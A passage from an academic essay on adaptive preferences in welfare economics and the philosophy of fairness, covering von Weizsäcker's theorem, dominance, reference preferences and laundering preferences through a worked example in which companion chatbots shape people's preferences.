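A more general defence begins from the fact that all preferences have causes. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares choices in a free society to votes. Election officials count a ballot whatever led the voter to mark it that way, and von Weizsäcker thinks freedom of choice in general means that the causes of a decision have no bearing on its legitimacy. The comparison is imperfect because everyone gets one vote, whereas a preference ordering in a fairness criterion helps to decide how much a person receives. Von Weizsäcker also notes that secret ballots shield voters from pressure, so his example allows officials to ignore a voter's reasons but still gives them cause to care whether anyone was pressuring the voter.

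Many philosophers treat adaptive preferences as exceptions that force them to revise their theories of morality, justice or what is good for a person. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that if the standard examples are troubling, their being adaptive cannot explain why. He takes no stand on whether they are troubling.

Two cases help to show why someone might doubt that adaptation by itself makes a preference suspect. A middle-aged runner who stops wanting to win Olympic medals has adapted to what is feasible, and few people would want the old ambition back. A girl who never wished to go to school may not have adapted in Elster's sense, but her case is much more worrying.

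*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, argues that a change in preference is faulty when the person's reasons do not support it, as with the driver who stops caring about fuel efficiency. This restores some of adaptation's importance, because losing an option often changes what people want without giving them a reason to want something else. But advertising and infatuation can do the same, so an evaluator who accepted this account would have to look for unsupported changes from any cause, not just adaptation.

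The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He presumes that an adaptive preference is rational, partly because past choices and experiences shape ordinary preferences too. A person may love meatloaf because her mother made it well, and avoid high heels because her brothers laughed when she first tried to wear them. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal to tell good adaptive preferences from bad ones. If Bea thinks about her taste for solitude and endorses it, that preference gives her reasons to act, just as any other would.

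Bruckner admits that the right kind of reflection is hard to specify. People can endorse irrational preferences after some thought, but requiring full information and thorough criticism would disqualify nearly everyone. Oppression can also shape both people's preferences and how they appraise them, as it did for Friedman's woman who wanted to be rid of her disobedient wishes. Bruckner's test is therefore more useful to Bea in deciding how to live than to others in deciding what she is owed.

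### Disability

Many disabled people report that they would not choose to be without their disability. Critics sometimes dismiss these reports as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, rejects this use of the idea because it assumes that disability is the worse condition, which is what the people giving the reports dispute. Her later *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* defends the "mere-difference" view, on which a disability makes someone different but does not by itself make them worse off. Barnes thinks that critics of this view underestimate how unusual the problems of evidence are in philosophical discussions of disability.

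Ordinal criteria handle these reports better than satisfaction scores or blanket suspicion do. They count a cheerful amputee who would give half her income to have her leg back as worse off than an able-bodied person with the same income, but they don't count a deaf person who would give nothing to hear as worse off for being deaf. The deaf person therefore has no claim to extra resources on account of deafness, which someone who shares Barnes's view of disability might well reject.

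Jessica Begon separates two questions that this calculation combines: whether a preference is a good guide to a person's interests, and whether it is a good guide to what other people owe her. Calling a preference adaptive because it is a poor guide to what others owe her implies nothing about whether she is rational. A deaf person may be entitled to certain capabilities although she is content without them, just as Bea may be entitled to a bus service that would end her isolation although she has stopped minding it. Begon's distinction weakens the case for taking preferences as given, because it lets an evaluator respect how Bea wants to live without reducing her share when her wants are modest.

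### Von Weizsäcker's theorem

Economists worry about changing preferences because an economy can shape the preferences they use to judge it. Von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He suggests that the rod might still be usable if one knew how its length changed.

His proposal is that people value their present position more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were somewhere else. Let R(x) be the ordering that a person settles into after living with bundle x for long enough. Preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense if, for any bundles x and y:

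if y is better than x under R(x), then y is better than x under R(y)

The same must hold with "at least as good as" in place of "better than". Under this definition, a person in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences meet the definition trivially, while those of Elster's restless Parisian do not. The definition is much wider than Elster's, because it requires neither frustration nor an unavailable option. It covers ordinary habits, including the taste for potatoes that Prussian subjects acquired after their kings pressed them to eat the crop.

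A person with adaptive preferences may favour A when used to A and B when used to B. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, accepts a similar result, arguing that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, concedes that A and B cannot really be compared directly in such cases. He asks instead whether a person could get from one to the other by steps they would welcome. In an improvement sequence, each bundle is better than the last by the preferences the person formed while living with the last. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would rather follow such a sequence than stay where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change on the way.

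The definition alone does not rule out a sequence of improvements that returns to its starting point, which would make the idea of improvement meaningless. Suppose a person used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once used to B, the person ranks C first, then B, then A. Once used to C, the person ranks A first, then C, then B. Every pair of bundles satisfies the definition, but the person will gladly move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

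Von Weizsäcker therefore adds three assumptions:

- **Continuity:** a sufficiently small change in the bundles or in the person's preferences does not reverse a strict preference.
- **Non-satiation:** more of every good is better.
- **Regularity:** if two different orderings give two different indifference curves through the same bundle, the curves meet nowhere else.

With more than two goods, he also assumes, roughly, that if people would move from x to z by way of y, they would also do so by way of some mixture of x and z. In the simplest version of the model, where preferences fully adapt to each period's bundle by the next period, he proves that no improvement sequence returns to its starting point.

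A second theorem recovers something like an ordinary utility function. If no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point, and what a person ends up buying at given prices does not depend on their initial tastes, then there is a fixed index V that is higher for y than for x exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. Economists can use V for cost-benefit analysis much as they would use fixed preferences. Von Weizsäcker warns that if initial tastes affect what the person ends up buying, the person may get stuck at a bundle that is better than its neighbours but not the best they could afford.

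### The theorem applied to Bea

Suppose Bea's weight on company always settles at her level of company, so that w = c. Her weight is 1 when she has all the company she wants and 1/2 when she has half of it. If she starts at Ana's bundle, (12, 1), she would refuse to move straight to (20, 0.5), which she scores at only 10. She would want an income of 24 to give up half her company.

Suppose she is instead offered twenty small trades, each of which takes about 3.4% of her remaining company, and her tastes settle after each one. She needs about 3.5% more income to accept the first trade, but only 1.8% more to accept the last, because by then she cares less about company. She will agree to every trade if her income rises to just under 20 by the end. She therefore reaches (20, 0.5) through trades she welcomed, although at the start she would have refused to move there in a single trade.

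She can't get back to (12, 1) in the same way. In logarithms, she accepts a change from (y, c) to (y′, c′) only if

ln y′ − ln y + c(ln c′ − ln c) > 0

Since c′ − c is always at least as large as c(ln c′ − ln c), her index V = ln y + c rises with every change she accepts. V is about 3.485 at (12, 1) and 3.496 at (20, 0.5), so no series of changes she accepts leads from (20, 0.5) to (12, 1).

The example also gives a reason to doubt that every improvement sequence is progress. A buyer who made one honest offer would have to pay Bea enough to bring her income to 24, while a buyer who went in small steps could stop at 20. The company behind a companion chatbot could likewise replace her evenings with friends for less compensation by doing it gradually. Von Weizsäcker's model also covers only the effect of a person's own past consumption on their preferences, so it does not cover a chatbot that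 talks her into wanting less company before she has given any up.

The theorem also does not determine who is worse off. V ranks only one person's bundles, and von Weizsäcker notes that distributional questions need a separate value judgment, as they do in traditional welfare economics. An evaluator could make that judgment by assuming that Ana's weight follows the same rule and calculating both women's equivalent incomes from V. Bea's would then be the income Y at which ln Y + 1 = ln 20 + 0.5, or about 12.1.

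| Ordering used for Bea | Bea's equivalent income | Ana's equivalent income | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation (w = 1) | 10 | 12 | Bea |
| After adaptation (w = 1/2) | 14.1 | 12 | Ana |
| Long-run index V | 12.1 | 12 | Ana, slightly |

None of these orderings would give Bea cyclic preferences, so consistency gives an evaluator no reason to choose one over another when deciding whether Ana owes Bea anything.

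## The case for judging everyone by a common standard

An evaluator can also ignore what Bea wants and judge her bundle by the same standard as everyone else's. If isolation or a chatbot leads her to value company less, her claim on other people stays the same. Economists and philosophers have proposed two versions. One compares bundles directly, and the other ranks them all by a single preference ordering that the evaluator chooses.

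### Carl and the dominance principle

Carl's bundle of income and company is (22, 0.6), and he puts a weight of 1 on company. Bea's bundle is (20, 0.5), and her weight has fallen to 1/2. Carl has more income and more company than Bea, and both of them would rather have his bundle. Yet his equivalent income is 22 × 0.6 = 13.2 and hers is 14.1, so a leximin rule applied to the two of them would transfer about 0.72 of income from Bea to Carl.

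This result violates the dominance principle, which holds that a person with more of everything than another is better off, whatever the two prefer. The envy test gives the same ranking as the principle here, since Bea scores Carl's bundle at 17.0 and envies him, while he doesn't envy her. Equivalent income gives a different ranking because it depends on how much people mind what they lack. Carl would pay 8.8 to have all the company he wants, and Bea would pay only 5.9.

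Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, gives a reason to accept such results. A person with more of every good may be far from the mix that suits them, while a person with less may be close to theirs. Carl would gladly swap his bundle for (13.6, 0.98), which Bea would think worse than what she already has. This defence is good if Bea has always liked solitude, but much weaker if years of isolation shaped her tastes to fit her bundle, since her mix then suits her only because she could not get a better one.

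If the evaluator applies a weight of 1 to everyone, Carl scores 13.2, Ana 12 and Bea 10, so Bea is again the worst off of the three.

### Comparing bundles directly

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is the best-known standard that does not depend on preferences. She presents it as universal, though she expects its details to vary between societies. Decancq and colleagues explain that she also rejects trade-offs between the capabilities, so a person who falls below the minimum on any one of them counts as deprived. If the minimums are an income of 10 and a company level of 0.55, only Bea is deprived, however little she minds her shortage of company. But if the minimum income is 15, Ana is deprived too, and the method provides no way to judge whether her shortage of income matters more than Bea's shortage of company.

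Sen leaves the list open and wants each society to settle it through public discussion. Decancq and colleagues ask whether such a discussion would produce a real consensus or only a compromise, and whether the majority or the most outspoken people would dominate it. A survey by Sabina Alkire found strong similarities between proposed lists that rest on very different theories, and most lists include the quality of people's social interactions.

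Sen suggests comparing bundles by the intersection approach, in which the evaluator collects all the reasonable ways of weighting the dimensions and accepts only the comparisons on which they all agree. Carl's bundle beats Bea's at any positive weight on company, so that comparison always holds. Ana's bundle beats Bea's if all the reasonable weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but the approach can't rank the two bundles if the evaluator also admits a weight of 1/2. Sen thought that shared judgments could take us "quite a distance", but they settle fewer comparisons if the evaluator has to admit weights that deprivation produced.

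The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs developed a similar test, undominated diversity, from an idea of Bruce Ackerman's. It covers a person's whole endowment, including health and talents as well as wealth. One endowment dominates another if everyone in the society prefers it, and anyone whose endowment is dominated is owed compensation until at least one person prefers theirs.

This test is sensitive to adaptation. Suppose Ana, Bea and Carl are the whole society and their bundles count as endowments. When all three have a weight of 1, they all prefer Carl's bundle to Bea's until he has given her about 2.91, and they all prefer Ana's to Bea's until Ana has given her 1.33. If Bea's weight falls to 1/2, Carl owes her only 1.96, because Bea starts to prefer her own bundle once she has received that much, and Ana owes her nothing. Van Parijs counts only preferences that people hold with a proper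 understanding of the endowments, but Bea may understand both bundles fully and still have adapted.

### One ordering for everyone

The other version of the common standard judges everyone's bundle by reference preferences, a single ordering chosen by the evaluator. This ordering can compare any two bundles, including Ana's and Bea's, where neither person has more of everything.

Fleurbaey introduced a rule of this kind, conditional equality, into the theory of compensation in the 1990s. That theory separates circumstances that society should compensate people for, such as poor health, from characteristics it holds them responsible for. If people are held responsible for their preferences, conditional equality fixes a reference ordering and tries to make everyone's combination of resources and circumstances equally good by that ordering. What people receive then does not depend on their own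 preferences, so Bea gets no extra money for an expensive taste and loses none when her wants become modest. This fits the idea of responsibility for ends better than equivalent income does.

James Mirrlees's 1971 model of optimal income taxation, now the standard one, also uses one ordering for everyone, but only because it assumes that everyone has the same preferences over consumption and leisure. Fleurbaey and Trannoy point out in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (2003) that using a single function for everybody means either that people have identical preferences or that the planner is applying a paternalistic view of the good life. Models in which tastes for leisure differ must therefore use either people's own orderings or a reference ordering.

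In their work on taxing people with unequal skills, Fleurbaey and Maniquet combine people's own preferences with common reference preferences. Each person's own preferences determine which budget they would find exactly as good as their present position, and the reference preferences then rank those budgets. This method respects the Pareto principle, since a change that a person welcomes always raises the value of their budget. But it cannot also satisfy the dominance principle for bundles, which conflicts with any method that follows people's own preferences.

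### Why dominance conflicts with preferences

The conflict arises even if the evaluator respects preferences only when comparing two possible situations of the same person. Suppose Carl moves from (22, 0.6) to (13.6, 0.98), which raises his score from 13.2 to 13.3, so he prefers the move. Bea, whose weight is still 1/2, moves from (20, 0.5) to (13.8, 0.99). Her score falls from 14.1 to 13.7, so she would rather have stayed. An evaluator who respects both preferences and dominance must accept four comparisons:

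1. Carl is better off with (13.6, 0.98) than with (22, 0.6), because he prefers it.
2. Carl with (22, 0.6) is better off than Bea with (20, 0.5), because he has more of both goods.
3. Bea is better off with (20, 0.5) than with (13.8, 0.99), because she prefers it.
4. Bea with (13.8, 0.99) is better off than Carl with (13.6, 0.98), because she has more of both goods.

Together these imply that Carl with (13.6, 0.98) is better off than himself with the same bundle, which is impossible.

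The same cycle arises for any two bundles P and Q where Carl prefers P and Bea prefers Q. Suppose Carl starts with slightly more than Q and Bea with slightly less than Q. Carl then moves to slightly less than P, and Bea moves to slightly more than P. If the differences are small enough, Carl still prefers his new bundle and Bea still prefers her old one. Fleurbaey proves that an evaluator who applies dominance to all bundles can respect people's preferences only if everyone ranks those bundles identically. If their rankings differ, an evaluator who respects preferences can apply dominance only along a path of bundles where each has more of everything than the one before.

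Leaving hard cases unranked does not avoid the cycle, because the four comparisons are enough to produce it. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show that even Sen's intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, replace the Pareto principle with a weaker condition, minimal relativism, which requires only some minimal respect for differences between individuals' evaluations or between communities' norms. This weaker condition still conflicts with dominance. *Liberal Resourcism* finds the same incoherence in theories that measure advantage by resources but use each person's own idea of the good life to rank the bundles that person might have.

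If well-being does not jump when a bundle changes very slightly, dominance also implies that two people with the same bundle are always equally well off, whatever they want. Fleurbaey calls an index with this property perfectionist. Suppose an evaluator accepts dominance but thinks that Bea is better off with (20, 0.5) than Carl would be with the same bundle, since he minds isolation more. Carl would then still be worse off than Bea with a tiny amount more of both goods, but dominance implies that he would be better off.

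Nussbaum and Sen care about what people are able to do as well as what they end up with, so one could try to apply dominance to sets of opportunities instead of bundles. Ignoring preferences may then seem less objectionable, because each person still chooses from the set. Fleurbaey shows that the same cycle arises, and argues that people should also have a say in which opportunities they get. For example, a person who only wants to visit her sister is better served by a good bus service than by a large choice of evening classes.

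Opportunities for company are also hard to define, because they depend on other people's choices. Decancq and colleagues describe a version of this problem raised by Kaushik Basu, in which one person's options in a market depend on what others choose to buy. Bea may be legally and financially able to spend evenings with her neighbours, but she can't if they prefer to stay in with their chatbots.

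### Transfers that make both people worse off

Dominance looks most attractive as a guide to redistribution, where it supports transferring goods from a person with more of everything to one with less. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that this transfer principle conflicts with the Pareto principle unless it is limited to people with identical preferences, as Fleurbaey and Maniquet's version is.

An example with Carl and Bea shows how the conflict arises. Suppose both company and money can pass between them, for instance because friends divide their visits between the two. Carl's weight is 1 and Bea's is 1/2, and each person's score uses their own weight.

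| Allocation | Carl's bundle | Bea's bundle | Carl's score | Bea's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (21, 0.6) | (20, 0.4) | 12.60 | 12.65 |
| B | (21, 0.51) | (20, 0.49) | 10.71 | 14.00 |
| C | (10.9, 0.99) | (14.2, 1) | 10.79 | 14.20 |
| D | (12.5, 0.99) | (12.6, 1) | 12.38 | 12.60 |

In A, Carl has more of both goods. Transferring some of his company to Bea leads to B, which is fairer under the transfer principle. Both people prefer C to B, so moving to C is an improvement under the Pareto principle. In C, Bea has more of both goods, and transferring 1.6 of her income to Carl leads to D, which is again fairer under the transfer principle. But both people prefer A to D, so the three apparent improvements have left each of them worse off by their own judgment.

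Each transfer takes something that the giver values more than the receiver does. Carl gives up company, and Bea gives up income, which matters more to her, relative to company, than it does to Carl. If both had the same preferences, an evaluator could satisfy both principles by adding up suitably chosen scores.

The total amounts of income and company differ between A and C. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that such a cycle cannot arise when two people share a fixed total, but can when three or more do. They also consider giving either the Pareto principle or the transfer principle priority, and using the other only to compare allocations that the first does not rank. Cycles remain whichever principle comes first.

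They think the conflict counts against dominance only when information about preferences is available and ethically acceptable to use. They illustrate the second condition with the black market for kidneys in some developing countries, which reveals how much money poor people would accept for a kidney. Few of us would want a measure of welfare to rely on that price. Someone who defends a common standard can argue that Bea's preference is similar, because her isolation led her to put less weight on company. If that is right, we need not follow the Pareto principle in her case, and the cycle is no longer a reason to reject dominance. But this argument requires a judgment about how Bea's preference arose, which the common standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

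### The cost to Bea

With a reference weight of 1, moving the adapted Bea from (20, 0.5) to (12, 1) raises her score from 10 to 12. By her own ordering, the move lowers her score from 14.1 to 12, so she objects. Under the reference ordering, ending her isolation is an improvement as long as she keeps an income above 10, while Bea would want to keep at least 14.1.

Adler and Decancq's autonomy objection to overriding people's preferences is stronger here than in a comparison between two people, because nobody else's claim is involved and the evaluator is telling Bea that she is wrong about her own life.

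Fleurbaey describes Arneson's related objection to Rawls's index of primary goods as a dilemma. If the index weights the goods the same way for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that it imposes someone else's idea of the good life on them. If the weights follow each person's preferences, Rawls's theory seems to turn into one that measures welfare. Equivalent income avoids the second problem because it follows preferences without measuring satisfaction, but a common reference ordering still faces the first.

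The harm to Bea also depends on what officials use the reference ordering for. If they use it only to decide how much money people receive, Bea has little to complain about. Ana would owe her 1.33, which makes Bea better off by any ordering that values income. The conflict arises when officials have to choose what form the help should take. Suppose they could either give Bea 12 in cash or spend the same amount on a programme that gives her all the company she wants.

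| | Cash: (32, 0.5) | Programme: (20, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the reference weight of 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Score at Bea's own weight of 1/2 | 22.6 | 20 |

The reference ordering favours the programme, but Bea would rather have the money. Officials could use the reference ordering to decide that she is owed something worth 12 and then let her choose, much as Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities without forcing people to use them. This policy seems sensible, but it mixes two standards, and the results on dominance and transfers show that such a mixture cannot in general rank all allocations consistently.

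### Choosing the reference

The reference ordering does not affect how Carl compares with Bea, as long as company has a positive weight, but it does determine how Ana compares with Bea. Ana scores 12 at any reference weight, so her ranking against Bea reverses at a reference weight of about 0.74, the same threshold as when Bea's own weight fell.

| Weight used | Ana | Bea | Carl | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
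| Each person's own | 12 | 14.1 | 13.2 | Ana |
| 0.5 for everyone | 12 | 14.1 | 17.0 | Ana |
| 0.74 for everyone | 12 | 12.0 | 15.1 | Ana and Bea, about equally |
| 1 for everyone | 12 | 10 | 13.2 | Bea |

One option is to use the population's median weight, which is 1 in this group of three, so Bea has a claim on Ana. This spares officials from deciding how much company ought to matter, but it is hard to see why a society's typical view should settle how badly off an isolated person is. If most people in a town were isolated and had adapted, the median would be low and isolation would hardly count as a disadvantage.

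Rawls suggested looking at the least advantaged group and asking which combination of primary goods it would be rational for a representative member to prefer. He thought there was usually no need to weight the goods for anyone else, because better-off people often have more of each. The example of Ana and Bea shows what can happen when they don't. If the evaluator starts by treating Bea as the least advantaged and uses her weight of 1/2, Ana comes out worse off, but if the evaluator then switches to Ana's weight of 1, Bea does. Neither woman is worse off when her own weight is used, so the procedure never settles. This supports Kenneth Arrow's 1973 complaint that weighting different primary goods is in principle as difficult as comparing people's well-being.

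The evaluator could instead use the preferences of people who are well placed to judge, such as those who have plenty of company. They know what Bea is missing and have not had to adapt to its absence. But some of them have company because they cared enough to seek it out, so they may give it more weight than Bea would have even if she had never been isolated. They may also know little about solitude. An evaluator who wanted people with experience of both would have to find some whose preferences neither experience had distorted.

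A more direct approach is to defend a weight on ethical grounds, for example by arguing that no one can live well with half the company they need to flourish. This avoids relying on anyone's preferences, which may have adapted. But a general argument that company matters is rarely precise enough to decide between a weight of 0.7 and one of 0.8, and in this example that difference determines whether money goes from Ana to Bea or from Bea to Ana.

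People who take preferences as given face a version of the same choice. In *Fairness and Well-Being*, Maniquet (2015) considers measures that follow each person's ranking of their own bundles. Under one of his axioms, such a measure must contain an ordering, the "best preferences", whose holder is at least as well off as anyone else with the same bundle. In the example, the best preferences for equivalent income are those of someone with a weight of 0, who cares only about income. When Bea's weight falls, her preferences move towards this benchmark, so her equivalent income rises. Maniquet's axioms do not determine which ordering to use as the benchmark. But a measure with such a benchmark always follows Bea's ranking of her own bundles, whereas a reference ordering applied directly to bundles can contradict it.

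### Reference preferences in a population shaped by AI

A reference ordering taken from the population protects Bea only until enough other people's preferences change too. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 have a weight of 1 and 40 have a weight of 1/2. The median is 1, so Bea has a claim on Ana. If companion chatbots then lower the weight of eleven more people to 1/2, the median falls to 1/2 and Ana has a claim on Bea instead.

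That happens even if neither woman has ever used a chatbot and both still have a weight of 1. Both prefer Ana's bundle to Bea's, but the reference ordering now counts Ana as worse off, which violates the same-preference principle. Equivalent income satisfies that principle. Using each person's own ordering would have limited the chatbots' effect to the eleven people whose preferences they changed. Small changes don't move the median, but a large one does, and it then affects how everyone is judged. Using the mean would make the effect more gradual, but the result would still reverse once about 53 of the 100 people had a weight of 1/2.

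Evaluators could try to avoid relying on preferences shaped by chatbots by using the preferences people had before chatbots arrived. But that would exclude what people have learned since, as when someone discovers through a chatbot that they enjoy solitude, and the older preferences may reflect earlier deprivation. Evaluators could instead use the preferences of people who do not use chatbots. These people may avoid chatbots because they already value company more than most people do, and they may still have changed their habits because their friends now go out less. The preferences of a well-placed group may also be shaped by chatbots if its members use the same products as everyone else.

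A weight defended on ethical grounds is more robust than a median because it does not change automatically when preferences change. But people still have to make and accept the ethical argument. If Sen's public discussion sets the standard, and conversational AI has influenced the participants, AI may influence the standard too. Even so, participants have to give reasons for a lower weight on company, and others can challenge those reasons, whereas a median can fall without anyone arguing for it.

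Direct comparisons of bundles are more robust. Carl has more income and more company than Bea, whatever anyone prefers. But the comparison does depend on what counts as company. If conversation with a chatbot counts and raises Bea's level from 0.5 to 0.71, she has more company than Carl and he no longer dominates her. People who draw up capability lists already face such questions. In David Clark's interviews, many poor South Africans considered Coca-Cola very important, partly because it helped them relax and made social life easier. Decancq and colleagues, who mention these interviews, ask whether the opportunity to drink it is really a crucial dimension of life. One can answer that friendship belongs on the list and Coca-Cola is only a means to it. The answer is less obvious for a chatbot, because some users may value the conversation for its own sake. An evaluator who doubts their judgment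 will need another way to decide whether the conversation gives them what friends would.

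## The case for laundering preferences

An evaluator might doubt how Bea ranks evenings with a chatbot against evenings with friends, and ask what she would want if she knew more about both or thought about them more carefully. Laundering means replacing a person's actual preferences with corrected ones like these, then applying the fairness criterion as before. Bea's equivalent income would still depend on a weight that is supposed to be her own, so laundering seems to let the evaluator respect her view of a good life without deferring to her mistakes.

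The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends the idea in *Laundering preferences* (1995). Utilitarianism and similar theories seem to require counting a sadist's wants alongside a starving person's. The usual remedy is to give people rights that protect them from each other's nastier wishes. Goodin thinks this remedy is premature because it treats a preference as only a ranking. If we also knew why people want things and how their wants fit together, we might find reasons within their own preferences for disregarding some of them.

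The mildest proposals for laundering preferences correct false beliefs, and the most drastic remove preferences because of their content or origin.

### Correcting mistakes of fact

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known account of corrected preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good for them, a principle he called preference autonomy. On this view, what someone wants can be bad for them only if it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level.

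In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for the wrong medicine because he thinks it works best. The evaluator keeps Ron's wish to get well and replaces only his belief about the medicines. Mistakes can also make choices a poor guide to preferences. *Behavioral Fair Social Choice* (Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2012) mentions a foreign visitor to London who forgets to look right before crossing the road and is killed by a car. The visitor's decision to cross does not show a preference for dying.

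Suppose Bea thinks that evenings with other people would do nothing for her, because the only gatherings she remembers are dull office parties. She would pay nothing for more company, so her weight on it appears to be 0 and her equivalent income 20. A leximin rule would take 4 from her and give it to Ana. If Bea is wrong about the evenings, and learning the facts would restore her old weight of 1, her equivalent income is actually 10, and the rule should instead take 1.33 from Ana and give it to Bea.

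Facts can also help settle whether talking to a chatbot counts as company. Bea might value the conversations because she believes they are private, when in fact staff at the firm that runs the chatbot read them. If she would stop confiding in it once she knew, her own values give the evaluator a reason not to count the conversations as company.

Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so Harsanyi suggests inferring them from the person's other preferences, such as Ron's wish to get well, and from what knowledgeable people want. If most people who have experienced some benefit value it highly, Harsanyi thinks we can reasonably assume that someone with no interest in it would value it about as much if better informed. He makes an exception for people with a special difficulty, such as those who find it hard to make or keep friends.

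An evaluator who relied on this second kind of evidence would give Bea a weight near 1 whether she was misinformed or had really changed, and so would come close to judging her by a common standard. Yet Harsanyi's definition doesn't require informed people to agree. He says their preferences will still differ because of innate drives, experiences and social influences. Years of isolation are one such experience, so Bea could be fully informed and still have a weight of 1/2.

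### Correcting faulty reasoning

Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that rest on careless thinking. People learn much of what they want largely unconsciously, and they can carry an attitude over to cases where it makes no sense. For example, someone may dislike a new acquaintance because his accent reminds them of a bad teacher they once had. If Bea avoids her neighbours for a reason like this, an evaluator can disregard the aversion and keep her other values.

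Harsanyi calls some preferences spurious, meaning they are not really the person's own. One example is a compulsion to wash one's hands repeatedly. Another is the taste of someone who has pretended to like fashionable things for so long that they no longer know what they actually like.

A person may also be unable to act on a preference. In *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, the chapter before *Laundering preferences*, Goodin discusses smokers who have tried and failed to quit. Their purchases suggest that they prefer smoking, but Goodin regards the failed attempts as better evidence of what they want. By the same reasoning, if Bea had tried several times to spend fewer evenings with her chatbot, her hours of use would be poor evidence of her preference ordering.

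Reasoning alone may not determine the corrected preference. Suppose Bea would pay 5.9 of her income of 20 to get all the company she wants, which implies a weight of 1/2. She also says that if she already had all that company and the same income, she would give up half the company only for another 20 of income, which implies a weight of 1. The answers conflict, but logic does not show which to keep. Her equivalent income is 14.1 if the evaluator keeps the first answer and 10 if the evaluator keeps the second.

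Such conflicts are common because people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert suggest that an evaluator might, on ethical grounds, give less weight to a person's starting point, especially when judging a transfer from rich to poor. They don't claim that caring about the starting point is always a mistake, and they expect some people to reject the ethical argument. If they are right, even resolving an inconsistency can require a value judgment. It isn't obvious what that judgment implies in Bea's case, since both of her answers depend on a starting point.

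### Imagining full information and experience

Fairness theorists want to respect people's considered preferences, which Fleurbaey and Schokkaert call authentic preferences. These are the preferences about a good life that people would reveal if they were well informed and in good enough circumstances, considered all the relevant aspects of life, and were not misled by cues around them. The evaluator keeps the person's basic concerns but asks what the person would judge under these better conditions.

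It is hard to find out what these preferences are. Interviews, experiments, real choices and satisfaction surveys all influence the answers they produce. People may also be unsure about lives far from their own. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert ask whether someone who has been ill for many years can judge what trade-offs they would make in nearly perfect health. Equivalent income requires this kind of judgment. Bea would have to say what income would make a life with all the company she wants as good as her present life, although she may hardly remember such company.

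One response is to supply the missing experience. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Any desire that survives counts as rational. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might survive the procedure even if the addict had concluded, after careful thought, that life would be better without the drug. He sees no reason to let a psychological procedure overrule the addict's judgment.

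Experience can inform people, but it can also change their tastes. James Griffin, another philosopher, describes a person who dislikes caviar but would love it after training their palate. It would be odd to conclude that the person's informed preference is to eat caviar now. Harsanyi solves this by treating eating caviar with a trained palate and eating it with an untrained one as different outcomes, so a fully informed person can want the first and not the second.

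Bea may have lost the habit of company in much the same way. Suppose she knows that an evening out would be a strain at first, and that after a year her weight on company would return to 1. She can then predict that she would come to rank Ana's bundle above her present one, but knowing this does not change how she ranks them now. Harsanyi's theory uses only a person's present informed preferences, so it would treat Ana as worse off.

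If an evaluator instead let Bea live with company for a year and used the weight she has at the end, that weight would reflect the effect of the year as well as what she learned from it. The farm worker who moves to the city raises the same difficulty.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person may not be able to have full information. To compare all the lives open to her, Bea would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person whose experience is partly shaped by unfamiliarity with the outside world. Someone who already knew the alternatives could not have that experience. The experience of a contented recluse who has never had a close friend may depend on unfamiliarity in a similar way.

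Living the lives one after another would not solve this, because the earlier lives would affect how the person experienced the later ones. Sobel also considered a version in which the person forgets each life before starting the next, then remembers them all at once. But it is hard to know how anyone would react to remembering so many conflicting lives, or why their reaction should be a good guide to anything.

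Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. How a person responds to information depends on their character, and appreciating very different lives may take traits that cannot be combined in one person. Even if the fully informed Bea had all these traits, she might be so unlike the actual Bea that her advice would carry no authority for the actual Bea.

A defender can reply by weakening the requirement. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert require only sufficiently good circumstances, and Harsanyi's definition includes only the relevant facts. To compare Ana's bundle with her own, Bea needs to understand two lives that differ in income and company, and many people have experienced both kinds. This reply seems good for ordinary comparisons. It is less convincing for someone isolated since childhood, which is the kind of case where an evaluator would most like to correct the preference.

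Even this small amount of information has to come in some order. Suppose Bea first hears how kind her neighbours were when someone fell ill, and then about their quarrels. She may see the quarrels as something that comes with a close community. If she hears about the quarrels first, the kindness may look like an exception. She learns the same facts either way, but their order could change how much weight she gives to company. The philosopher David Velleman argued similarly in 1988 that a fact can move us differently depending on whether we meet it in words or in pictures.

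The evaluator could ask Bea to go over everything again until the order no longer affected her view. That may work if one order had led her to overlook something. But if each order leaves her with a different view that is stable and reasonable, she has more than one informed preference, and the evaluator needs a further reason to choose between them.

### Removing preferences because of their content

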